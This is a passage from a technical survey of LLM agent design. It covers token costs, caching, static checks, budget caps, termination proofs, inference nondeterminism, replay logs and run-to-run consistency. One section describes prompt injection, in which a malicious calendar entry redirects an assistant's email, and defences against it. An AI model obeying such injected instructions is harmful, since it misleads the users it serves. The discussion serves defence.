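Hu's bug-fix graph has 10 nodes and 11 edges. If every node called a model, with the same base and output sizes, the graph would use 20,000 + 11,000 = 31,000 tokens, less than half of the loop's total. In practice, the searches, reads and tests don't need a model. The remaining five nodes have seven incoming edges, so they need only 17,000 tokens, plus the tokens used to plan the graph.

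If the loop uses parallel calls to batch its steps exactly as the graph's six rounds do, it has accumulated 0, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 outputs before its six turns, so it sends 12,000 + 28,000 = 40,000 tokens. Batching alone closes nearly three quarters of the gap in tokens between the loop and the graph.

Guerin and Guerin say that a loop's token total grows with the square of the number of tool calls even with batching. That holds if batch size stays fixed as tasks grow. But if n calls are spread evenly over t turns, the history adds about n·k·(t − 1)/2 tokens, so the total grows much more slowly for tasks with many independent calls and few turns. Their estimate for the graph with a review after each wave has the same form, with the number of waves in place of t. In this comparison, the graph therefore saves tokens mainly when the loop takes more turns than the graph has waves.

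### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts with the same text. This suits a loop, because each turn's prompt begins with everything from the turn before. A graph's nodes can reuse only the instructions they have in common, and only if those are worded identically and come first in each prompt.

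Suppose a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, and storing it costs nothing extra. In the ten-turn loop, only 11,000 of the 65,000 tokens are new, so the run costs as much as 11,000 + 5,400 = 16,400 full-price tokens. The same calculation for the other designs gives:

| Design | Input tokens | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, ten turns | 65,000 | 16,400 |
| Loop, six batched turns | 40,000 | 13,900 |
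| Graph, same instructions for every node | 31,000 | 14,800 |
| Graph, different instructions for each node | 31,000 | 31,000 |

The batched loop is now the cheapest, and the graph with different instructions for each node is the most expensive. The loop incurs the full price of each output once, but the graph incurs the price of the analysis three times because three nodes use it. These figures assume perfect caching. Nodes that start together may each incur the full price of their shared instructions, and a cached history may expire while a slow tool runs.

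Cached tokens also take less time to process. Khan says this is why retrying operations added little time in another of the paper's experiments, even where it used noticeably more tokens.

Caching lowers the cost of a long history but doesn't shorten it. The ten-turn loop still has 11,000 tokens in its context window on its last turn, while no node in the graph has more than 4,000. If long histories make models less reliable, as Guerin and Guerin argue, caching doesn't solve that problem.

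### What a node doesn't see

The graph uses fewer tokens because it leaves out information, some of which may be useful. In the bug-fix graph, the report depends on the tests and the documentation, so the model writing it receives only those two outputs. They show that the tests passed, but they may not include what caused the bug or what the patch changed. In an agent loop, both are still in the history unless the harness has compacted it.

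Two more arrows, from the analysis and from the successful patch, would easily fix this case. They would add 2,000 tokens and wouldn't delay the report, since both steps finish before the tests do. Information that nobody expected is harder to plan for. For example, the helper file might contain a comment warning that another program relies on the faulty function. If the analysis omits the comment, the models that write the patches won't receive it.

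The graph could give every node the outputs of all the steps before it, not just its direct predecessors. For the bug fix, this means passing 37 outputs instead of 11, for a total of 57,000 tokens, not far below the loop's 65,000. Storing all the outputs and giving each node a tool to look them up would use fewer tokens. The model at that node then chooses what to read, and it may not look up a warning that its input doesn't mention.

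## What can be guaranteed before a run starts

A graph can leave a node without information it needs, but it also lets an operator know more about a run in advance. A run is predictable to the extent that someone can establish four things before it starts: the required order of its steps, the most steps and money it can use, the actions it can take, and a plan that a person can review.

| Known before the run | Fixed graph | Graph with branches a model picks | Agent loop |
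|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Which steps wait for which | The order along each possible path | Only what the harness enforces |
| Maximum steps and cost | Follows from the nodes, their retries and their limits | Follows from the most expensive path, if every cycle has a cap | Only from caps in the harness |
| Possible actions | Those named in the nodes | Those named on any branch | Every call the harness permits |
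| Plan to review | The steps that should run | The steps that might run | None, only the harness's rules |

The entries for graphs assume that each node names a specific action. Even then, a reviewer can see from the bug-fix graph that a patch comes before the tests, but not what the patch will change.

### Checking branches before a model picks one

An operator can check every branch of a graph before a run, even without knowing which one the model will pick. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph from programs written in four agent frameworks, including LangGraph, and tests it without running the agent. In one example, an agent sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal, drafts replies and sends them, but the developer has forgotten to connect the normal drafts to the sending step. A search through the graph finds this dead end immediately,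 while a test run finds it only if it includes a normal email.

The tool can also check whether a run could reach a sensitive action, such as a payment, without human approval. It deletes every approval node and looks for a path from the start to the payment. If it finds one, the model could pick a route that avoids approval. If it finds none, every route to the payment goes through an approval node, whatever the model writes. Passing the check doesn't establish that a refusal stops the payment, because a graph with an arrow from "refused" to the payment would also pass.

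In a test on 18 workflows, Xavier and colleagues found structural defects, such as dead ends, in 27 percent and missing approvals in 55 percent. They built the workflows themselves, so these figures don't show how common these defects are. The results apply only to the graph the tool checked, so a program that adds nodes during a run needs a new check.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) adds conditions that must hold before and after steps. For example, a test step might require a patch on disk, and the patch step would have to leave one there. Before the run, the system checks that every step's requirements will be met, assuming that each model call produces the result specified for its step. A model call may fail to do so, so the harness still has to check outputs during the run.

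### What a loop gets from its harness

An agent loop has no graph to check, but its harness can enforce many of the same limits. If the deployment tool won't run until the tests have passed on the current code, the operator knows in advance that the agent can't use it to deploy untested code. However, a precondition can only forbid an action, so the model may still finish without running the tests.

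A condition on stopping can prevent that. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the harness accepts a final answer only if each required claim cites a successful tool result and repeating the stated calculation gives the same value. Otherwise the loop continues. Such a loop also needs a step cap in case the evidence doesn't exist.

Permission checks limit which actions an agent can take. In KAIJU, ordinary code checks each tool call before it runs. The tool must be on an allowlist, and the call's impact (0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting) must not exceed a ceiling that the model can't change. With a ceiling of 1, a request to delete a file fails whatever reason the model gives. An outside service can then allow or refuse access to a particular resource, and the harness treats a missing reply as a refusal. Guerin and Guerin ran their agent loop behind the same checks as their graph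 executor, so this guarantee doesn't depend on having a graph. But an allowlist that includes an unrestricted shell guarantees very little, because a shell command can do almost anything. KAIJU therefore lets a call's impact depend on its arguments as well as the tool.

*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses DNA-sequencing data in a fixed sequence of 16 steps, each with its own agent loop and list of permitted tools. By default, the harness allows 200 tool calls per step, so one pass through all the steps makes at most 3,200 calls. An operator knows the order of the steps and this maximum beforehand, but not which calls the model will make.

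A model can reach a cap after it has already completed the work. This happened six times in 169 step executions, and the harness inspected the files on disk and marked those steps successful. It did the same nine times when the model reported failure despite valid output.

The actual maximum number of retries can also differ from the designed one. Guo and colleagues intended their system to retry a failed step once and then call a repair agent. When they removed a file that had no backup, the system retried the step five times, never called the repair agent, and timed out.

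### Turning a step cap into a spending cap

A step cap limits cost only if the cost of each step is also limited. The loop in the earlier token calculation starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and adds at most 1,000 per turn. Over 200 turns, it would send up to 20.3 million input tokens, about 300 times the maximum for ten turns. That limit is valid but too high to be much use as a budget.

An average is no safer, because token use on the same task can vary more than tenfold between runs (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, *TokenCast*, 2026). When asked for an estimate beforehand, models can roughly identify expensive tasks, but not accurately enough for providers to set fixed prices (*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026).

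A spending cap is more direct, but the harness has to enforce it before each call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets and notes that common safeguards often detect overspending only after the call that caused it. To prevent this, the harness must reserve the most a call could cost and refuse the call if the remaining budget can't cover that amount.

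Parallel subagents make a spending cap harder to enforce. If five subagents each see a remaining budget of $1 and then spend 60 cents, they spend $3 in total. In Khan's test, subagents without coordination exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. A shared counter that let only one subagent at a time check and reserve money prevented this in all 30.

Khan's default method reserves the maximum, which was four to six times what calls actually cost, so it can refuse work that would have fitted the budget. It also gives no firm guarantee for reasoning models, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover.

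### Node states and recovery levels in Hu's design

Hu tries to derive a limit from the graph itself. Each node is in one of ten states, and in a normal run it goes from pending to ready, running and executed. A node can also be waiting for human approval, blocked, or failed_retryable, meaning it failed but may try again. Once a node is executed, failed, cancelled or skipped, its state never changes.

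When a node fails, the system has three ways to recover:

| Level | Typical cause | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A network error or timeout | Nothing, the node runs again |
| Patch | Output that breaks the node's contract | The node's configuration |
| Replan | A missing dependency | The graph, in a new plan version |

The system must exhaust each level before moving to the next. A model may diagnose the failure, but it can't skip levels to make a new plan.

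The patch level doesn't work with the state changes that Hu permits. If the analysis fails and its only retry also fails, it enters the failed state, which is final. A patch can then change its configuration, but the system can't run the analysis again. Patching before the retry would break the rule that retries come first. The simplest fix is to reserve one extra attempt for after a patch.

### Does every node reach a final state?

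Hu's termination theorem applies to a finite acyclic graph in which each node v has a time limit τ_v and may retry b_v times. It claims that every node reaches a final state, and that the run takes at most

Σ_v τ_v · (b_v + 1)

plus any time spent waiting for people. The argument is that each node can make only b_v + 1 attempts, each attempt has a time limit, and nodes never leave a final state.

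The proof also claims that the number of state changes can't exceed the number of nodes times six, the number of non-final states. This would be true if a node could enter each state only once, but a retry sends it back to pending. With one retry, a node can go through:

pending → ready → running → failed_retryable → pending → ready → running → executed

That is seven changes, one more than the proof allows. Each attempt can involve up to four changes, so the correct limit for a node that needs no approval is 4 · (b_v + 1), or eight here. The limit is still finite, so this mistake alone doesn't undermine the theorem.

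Human approval is a bigger problem. After someone approves a node, it returns to ready and then to running, where the same rule can require approval again. Each wait has a time limit, but there is no limit on how many waits can occur. Recording the approval would fix this.

The theorem doesn't hold when a node's predecessor fails permanently. Suppose B needs A, and A fails. Hu lets a pending node change only to ready, and B can't become ready unless A succeeds, so B stays pending forever. B's time limit doesn't help because it applies only while B is running. The design needs a rule that cancels a pending node once it can no longer start.

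With these corrections, the theorem holds for one plan version. If every step in the bug fix had one retry and a time limit of twice its usual duration, the run would take at most 724 seconds, compared with 123 seconds when all goes well.

The theorem doesn't cover replanning, so limiting a whole task requires both the cap on plan versions suggested earlier and a cap on the size of each version.

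### A repair budget for the whole graph

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, extend Hu's approach to allow a failed node to restart an earlier node that has already finished. In the bug fix, failed tests could send the work back to the patch step without a new plan version. If each node v may make m_v attempts per round and the graph may have R repair rounds, the total number of attempts is at most

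(R + 1) · Σ_v m_v

A graph with ten nodes, two attempts per node and three repair rounds can make at most 80 attempts. An operator can calculate this limit from the configuration file before the run.

R has to apply to the whole graph. A repair gives the restarted nodes new attempts because they may have used up their old ones. If the test node had its own repair allowance and each repair renewed that too, failed tests could restart the patch step forever.

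Without a hard cap, an operator can at best limit the average number of attempts. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) considers a process with four stages, in which each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. The process takes 4/δ attempts on average, or eight if δ is 0.5, and the probability of a much longer run falls quickly with its length. But this assumes that δ stays the same. If the model keeps writing the same broken patch, much as ReAct repeated useless actions, only a hard cap will stop it.

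A cap on attempts guarantees that a loop will stop, but not that it will succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a loop that used up all its attempts on every run and accomplished nothing because the agent process was returning empty output.

### When a wrong output passes its check

Even if every node succeeds according to its checker, some outputs may be wrong. Hu's soundness theorem tries to limit this risk. If p_v is the reliability of the checker at node v and the checkers' errors are independent, then

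Pr(all outputs correct) ≥ Π_v p_v

If ten nodes each have a reliability of 0.95, the product of their reliabilities is about 0.60, so checkers that seem reliable individually can still leave considerable doubt about the whole run.

A more basic problem is what the theorem means by reliability. Hu calls 1 − p_v the probability of a false positive, which normally means the share of wrong outputs that pass. But an operator needs to know how likely a passing output is to be correct, which also depends on how often the model is right.

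Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs are correct and all 20 pass. If 5 percent of the 80 wrong ones also pass, then 20 of the 24 passing outputs are correct, or 83 percent. With ten independent nodes like this, the chance that all the outputs are correct is about 16 percent, compared with the supposed minimum of 60 percent.

More generally, if q is the share of outputs that are correct, α is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and all correct outputs pass, then

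Pr(correct, given that it passed) = q / (q + (1 − q) · α)

If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the same checker gives a probability above 99 percent. The theorem holds if p_v is this probability, but then p_v depends on how often the model is right as well as on the checker.

Retries give wrong outputs more chances to pass, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that Hu's formula leaves this out. In the example, the system accepts a wrong output 4 percent of the time with a single attempt and 9 percent with up to three independent attempts. The chance of accepting a correct output also rises, from 20 to 47 percent, so retrying can still be worthwhile.

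Measuring α is difficult too. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged correct work to test the checkers in their own catalogue of agent tasks, and found 47 defects in them. One checker tested whether a set of accounts balanced, so it passed a worker that had deleted every entry. After repairs, the checkers passed none of 209 damaged outputs, but without further changes they passed 23.3 percent of outputs damaged in new ways. At that rate, if 20 percent of outputs were correct, only 52 percent of those that passed would be correct.

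RADAgent's file checks caught 39 of 87 deliberately introduced faults. The checks mainly test whether files exist and have the right structure, so they can miss wrong numbers in a well-formed file. These checks are useful and rescued 15 finished steps, but passing them doesn't establish that a scientific result is right.

### The first patch to finish wins

A fixed scheduling policy doesn't guarantee a fixed result, because the result can depend on how long each step takes. In the bug-fix graph, the two patches start in a fixed order, but the either-or join, which Hu calls any_of, sends the first to finish to the tests, and the executor skips the other. Suppose patch A would fail the tests and patch B would pass. If A takes 29 seconds and B takes 31, A goes to the tests and fails. If a slow server delays A by three seconds, B goes to the tests and passes, even though the graph, the scheduling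 policy and the text of both patches are the same.

Hu also gives conflicting rules for the slower patch. Under the definition of the join, the executor skips it even if it is already running, but the list of permitted state changes doesn't include running to skipped. Elsewhere, Hu says the design excludes parallel attempts in which one success cancels the rest. Hu's example of an excluded case, trying two fixes and stopping after one succeeds, is what the bug-fix graph does.

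That exclusion exists because a step stopped midway may leave partial results that need cleaning up. A half-finished patch, for instance, could easily change a function in one file but not the code that calls it in another. If the executor marks the patch as skipped without stopping it, the patch may keep changing files while the tests run.

A safer design gives each patch its own copy of the code, waits for both to finish, and tests them in a fixed order. Hu suggests a similar workaround, in which a later node waits for all the candidates and selects the best. But Hu's all_of join requires every candidate to succeed, so one failed patch would stop the node from selecting any. The join should wait until every candidate has finished, whether or not it succeeded, as Airflow allows.

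### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A fixed plan can also limit the damage from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before opening the calendar, the model writes a plan to read it and then send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add another action or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. If the plan took the address from the calendar, the entry could change the recipient too.

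The protection weakens if a model chooses later steps after reading the calendar. The attacker may influence which existing branch runs if the model picks the branch, or the new plan if the model replans. KAIJU's graph can grow in response to tool results, so its first plan doesn't limit what it does later, although its permission checks still do.

A harness can instead wait until the agent first reads untrusted text, then immediately and permanently remove every tool that an injection could misuse. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that this prevents any leak that a reference agent would not also make. The proof covers attacks that inject one tool call at a time on a schedule fixed in advance, and it assumes a trusted planner. Neither a fixed plan nor removing tools is enough if the user unknowingly pastes malicious instructions into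 the original request, because the model reads them before it writes the plan.

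## Repeating a run and replaying a record

A fixed plan limits what a run can do, but two runs of the same plan may still differ. People use "reproducibility" to mean at least four things, and a system that has one may lack the others.

| What repeats | Example | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The order of steps | A graph always searches, writes a summary and saves it | The summary, and so the saved file |
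| The output | Two runs both answer "quarantine this record" | One run looked up different data and also alerted a person |
| The final state of the world | Two runs leave identical patched code | One run read the files in another order and wrote a different report |
| A recorded run, through replay | The harness returns the stored receipt for an email | No email goes out, and a fresh run might write a different one |

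Two live runs can also match in every respect without being replayable, because replay needs a record of what each model and tool returned.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on synthetic financial cases. In all three runs of the quarantine example, a trade with a negative price, Claude Sonnet 4 chose quarantine, but it called the tool for alerting a person in only one. Across 50 such cases, it made the same decision in all three runs for 84 percent but called the same sequence of tools for only 26 percent. In three compliance cases, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order in every run but reached different decisions. The logs don't consistently include the tools' arguments and results, so they aren't enough to fully replay these runs.

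### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation, but a developer can control it with a seed, a starting value that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence every time. If the model's scores also repeat exactly, the text repeats at any temperature, not only at zero. *Batch Invariance*, part of the documentation for the widely used model-serving program vLLM, gives an example with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42.

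It isn't sufficient either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes generating 1,000 replies to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, which produced 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common reply appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would be identical less than 8 percent of the time.

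The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the serving software groups these sums differently depending on how many requests it is processing together. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the software may compute (a + b) + (c + d) when a request runs alone and ((a + b) + c) + d when it runs in a batch of four. If two candidate tokens have almost the same score, the tiny rounding difference between these sums can change which one scores highest. The replies then differ from that token on.

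The same request to a model can produce different replies because the output depends on the server's load from other requests, which the user can't see or control. Thinking Machines Lab found that the differences don't come from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same replies.

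Whether the server has cached an agent's history can have the same effect. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores a model produced from the same prompt with and without the cache. In vLLM's default mode, only 3 of 14 comparisons matched exactly for Llama 3.1 8B. A slow tool that lets the cache expire could therefore change the scores on the agent's next turn, although most such differences are probably too small to change a token.

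An agent's runs can differ even if its model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, because the prompts themselves can differ. A web search may return new pages, or another program may have changed a file. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that small differences in tool results can send an agent down a different path even when token selection is deterministic. A tester can freeze the tools' responses, but then needs a rule for handling requests the frozen set doesn't cover.

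The order in which steps finish can also change the prompt. Suppose a harness runs both river searches at once and adds each result to the history when it arrives. If the Rhine article arrives first in one run and second in another, the model receives different text on its next turn. Adding the results in the order they were requested avoids this.

### What identical outputs cost

The server can solve the rounding problem by using batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

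These routines are slower because they can't adapt to batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a small model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies in vLLM's default mode and 55 seconds in the first deterministic version. An improved attention routine reduced that to 42 seconds.

Larger models can slow down more. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut tokens per second by up to 74 percent. On one set of requests, the server took 124 seconds instead of 37 to finish generating text. The slowdown can also affect users who don't need determinism. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one deterministic request among eleven reduced the server's speed by 56 percent, because all eleven had to use the slower routines.

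CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps most of the fast routines and makes the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt by itself and then pads every batch to a fixed size, such as 256, with dummy entries. CoRun was 15 to 324 percent faster than the batch-invariant mode. However, with only one real request, it was slower once the padded size exceeded 64, so it suits a busy server. In LLM-42, the server generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a deterministic routine, and goes back if they don't match.

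A deterministic mode may also fail to reproduce results on some models. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode and the deterministic mode of SGLang, another serving program. vLLM's mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B both programs produced mismatched scores in every type of test, though a score mismatch doesn't necessarily change the text. Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a computer-checked proof. On a simulated agent workload, Vosti was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than the default modes.

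Vosti's guarantee applies to one model on one fixed setup, currently with a single GPU. It also does not ensure that the outputs are correct. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

People who use a hosted model mostly can't choose any of this. In its guide to the seed parameter, OpenAI promised only a best effort and warned that changes to its servers, perhaps a few times a year, could change the results. Some models don't let callers set the temperature, even to zero.

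### The chance that two runs take the same path

If an agent's choices are random draws, a short calculation gives the chance that two runs make the same ones. Suppose that at some step the agent picks action a with probability p(a), where an action is a tool call together with its arguments. Two independent runs both pick a with probability p(a)². Adding this up over all the actions gives the chance that they agree on that step, and multiplying over the steps gives the chance that they agree all the way:

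Pr(same path) = Π_t Σ_a p_t(a)²

Suppose an agent loop makes ten choices between two actions, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 each time. Two runs agree on any one choice with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and on all ten with probability 0.905¹⁰, or about 0.37. If a graph fixes nine of the choices and leaves one to the model, the probability that two runs agree on all ten is 0.905.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

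- The two runs are independent. Requests that reach the same server at the same moment may share a batch, and so share some of their rounding.
- As long as the runs have taken the same path, they have the same model, prompt and tool results.
- The chance of agreeing at each step doesn't depend on which actions came before. If it does, the exact answer is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the complete paths.

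The 0.37 figure is also only the chance that two runs take the same path. Two runs can read files in different orders and still write the same patch, so the chance that they reach the same final state may be well above 0.37. In the graph, the model can write something different inside a node even when the path stays the same.

An agent loop can be easier to repeat than a graph. If the model picks its most likely action with probability 0.999 at each of ten steps, two runs agree about 98 percent of the time. Two runs of a graph with a single 0.95 choice agree 90.5 percent of the time, and that figure assumes both runs use the same graph. If a model writes a new graph for each run, the runs may also disagree at the planning call.

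Agreement becomes less likely with more runs. For three runs, the squares become cubes, and the chance that all three take the same path through the ten-choice loop falls to about 0.21. Khatchadourian gives a similar example with a single choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, where three runs all agree 73 percent of the time and eight runs only 43 percent. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

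### Replaying a program from its log

Replay uses the model's recorded choice, so the model doesn't have to make the same choice again. Engineers developed this method for durable execution, in which a program continues after a crash as if nothing had happened. In Temporal, a well-known platform for durable execution, developers divide a program into workflow code, which determines what happens next, and activities, which handle all interaction with the outside world. Temporal stores each activity's result in a log called the Event History.

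Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as its example. The workflow looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. Suppose that the computer running it crashes just after the wait:

1. Another computer starts the workflow code from the beginning, with the original order as input.
2. The code asks for the distance. Temporal finds this request in the log and returns the stored answer without looking it up again.
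3. The code asks for a 30-minute timer. According to the log, the timer has already finished, so the code moves on at once.
4. The code asks to send the bill. The log has no entry for this, so the program is live again and the bill goes out.

This works only if the workflow code makes the same requests in the same order whenever it receives the same input and results. Temporal gives the example of a program that draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. In the original run the number is 84, so the log contains a timer. During replay the number is 14, so the code skips the timer and requests the next activity. That request doesn't match the log, so the replay can't continue.

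Reading the clock in workflow code can cause the same failure. Model calls are unpredictable too, but Temporal allows them as activities because it then logs their replies.

The log alone can't prevent every repeated action. If the computer crashes after the bill goes out but before Temporal has stored the result, a retry may send a second bill. Developers therefore try to make activities safe to repeat, for example by giving each bill a number that the payment system will accept only once.

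### Replaying an agent loop

The six-line agent loop has the division that Temporal requires. Given the same replies and results, its code always takes the same steps. For the river question, the log needs five entries: three model replies and two search results. To replay the run, the harness executes the same six lines but takes each reply and result from the log, without calling the model or the encyclopedia.

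*LogAct* (2026) contrasts durable workflows, which have predefined control flow, with agents, whose control flow the model decides as it goes. Replay requires only the code around the model to be deterministic, so this difference matters less for replay than it may seem. In an agent loop, that code is very short. A graph executor needs to log a little more than an agent loop does, because what it starts next can depend on which step finished first.

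In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that replays runs of agents that have no fixed workflow. Small programs react to changes in shared data, and some of them call a model. These programs may not read the clock, draw random numbers or generate new identifiers by themselves. ActiveGraph comes with a demonstration that researches three companies using 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. It produces an identical log each time because every response comes from a recording. Nakajima states that this determinism applies to replay, and that running the agent live can still give a different result.

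ActiveGraph does not stop developers from breaking the rules, but a strict replay detects this afterwards. It runs the programs again, compares each new event with the log and stops at the first difference.

A log also lets developers branch a run. They can replay the first 149 steps of a 200-step run without paying for model calls, change a setting at step 150, and continue live. In *L3M* (2026), replaying, continuing, rewinding and forking a session are the same operation, applied to a shorter or longer part of the log.

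The harness has to match each request to the right entry. ActiveGraph looks up model replies by the content of the request, which is ambiguous if an agent sends the same request twice and gets different replies. The bug-fix script described earlier could do this, since it uses the same text to ask for a patch in every round. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by checking a request's position in the run as well as its content.

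Luan and colleagues debug teams of agents by replaying a failed run up to a chosen point, making a change there and letting the agents continue live. If a developer reruns everything instead, a success may come from chance differences in the earlier steps rather than from the change. In their tests on 536 failed runs at temperature zero, a full rerun reproduced the same failure 68 percent of the time, and replay did so 81 percent of the time. Replay presumably fell short of 100 percent because the agents still ran live after the chosen point.

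Continuing live from a replay also requires the outside world to be in the right state. Luan and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the relevant external state is reset, isolated or restored. If the original run created a database and somebody has since deleted it, the replay will still show that the database exists, and the first live step that uses it will fail. LogAct describes saving and restoring an agent's whole environment as probably infeasible. Restoring a folder of code is more realistic than restoring a customer's inbox.

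### How Claude Code resumes a workflow

Claude Code applies the same method to its dynamic workflows, the scripts that a model writes to direct subagents. The script corresponds to Temporal's workflow code, and the runtime saves the result of each `agent()` call.

The runtime blocks the usual sources of variation so that a relaunched script repeats the same calls. `Date.now()`, `Math.random()` and `new Date()` without an argument raise an error. If the script needs the current time, the user or the main model has to pass it in.

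When a user relaunches a run, the runtime goes through the agents in the order they start. Anthropic's documentation gives these rules:

| Agent in the previous run | On relaunch |
|---|---|
| Completed, with the same prompt and no earlier agent that failed or changed | Returns its saved result |
| Still running when the user stopped the whole run | Starts over |
| Failed, or stopped individually by the user | Runs again, and so does every agent after it |
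| Completed, but its prompt has changed | Runs again, and so does every agent after it |

Suppose a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order, and only B fails. On relaunch, the runtime reuses A's saved result but runs B, C and D again, even though C and D had finished. If all four had finished and the user then edited the script to start C before B, the runtime would still reuse only A's result, because the second agent to start would be different.

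An executor with an explicit task graph could rerun only B and the steps that depend on it. In a large job, this can avoid many reruns. If a script starts 50 reviewers and one fails, a relaunch reruns about 26 of them on average, assuming each is equally likely to fail. A graph executor would rerun only the failed one if the reviews are independent.

The cautious rule still has some merit. The runtime can compare prompts, but an unchanged prompt doesn't prove that C is independent of B. If C read a file that B was supposed to change, C's saved result may be out of date once B succeeds. A task graph would have the same problem if its planner had left out the arrow from B to C.

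Matching agents by start order also works only if they start in the same order each time. In a pipeline that runs two agents for each file, the second agent starts when the first one finishes, so a slow reply can change the order. This may explain why, before version 2.1.305, relaunching an unedited script of this kind could rerun agents that had already completed.

The runtime saves one result per subagent, not one per step. If the user stops a run when a subagent is 40 tool calls into its work, that subagent has to start again from its prompt. A log of every model reply and tool result would let it continue from the fortieth call. A user who resumes the same session can relaunch the workflow from the saved results, but in a new session the workflow starts over.

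Restarting a subagent doesn't undo what it did. When a subagent stalls, the runtime starts a new attempt without the old transcript but leaves the first attempt's file changes in place. So the new attempt may begin with a half-finished edit and no record of why it is there. A script can reduce this risk by giving each attempt a fresh copy of the code and merging it only after the work passes its checks.

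## How much repeated agent runs differ

The chance that two runs take the same path depends on how strongly the model prefers each action, which developers usually can't look up. They can instead run the agent on one task many times and compare the traces. Yagubyan (2026) did this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* with six models and 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 1,140 traces.

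Yagubyan simulated the ten available tools so that the same request always returned the same result, which removed external variation. The temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers.

### Agreement on tools and on arguments

The study scores each pair of runs in two ways. For tool order, it counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one run's list of tool names into the other's:

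order agreement = 1 − edits / length of the longer list

For arguments, it compares the calls at the same position in both runs:

argument agreement = values in both calls / distinct values in either call

If two calls send Alice an email with the same subject but different text, they share two values (recipient and subject) out of four distinct ones, so they score 0.5. Calls to different tools score 0.

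Order agreement averaged 0.87 and argument agreement 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

| Model | Order agreement | Argument agreement | Distinct tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
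| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

The gap between the two averages comes partly from how they are scored. Suppose one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates an event, while another searches the inbox twice before doing the other two steps. The two lists differ by one edit, so order agreement is 0.75. But argument agreement compares calls by position, and the extra search moves every later call back by one. The second and third comparisons therefore involve different tools and score 0, so argument agreement is at most 0.33, even if both runs look up the same contact and create the same event. Yagubyan acknowledges this problem.

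When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60 percent of the time. Yagubyan recommends monitoring those two steps, but the runs were short, and even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average. If the first difference were equally likely at each of three steps, it would fall in the first two 67 percent of the time, so the 60 percent figure doesn't show that early steps are especially unstable.

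Longer runs are better evidence that runs diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs and found that they often diverged from one another within the first few percent of their tokens.

### Newer models

The models in Yagubyan's study date from 2024 and 2025. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested some newer models on HotpotQA, using ReAct-style agents that could search, open a document or answer. Ten runs of a question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences on average, depending on the model. An earlier version of the paper gave 2.0 to 4.2, the range Yagubyan cites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 varied least, and Llama 3.1 70B varied most. By the second step, Llama's runs had diverged on half the questions, compared with 4 to 6 percent for Claude and GPT-5.

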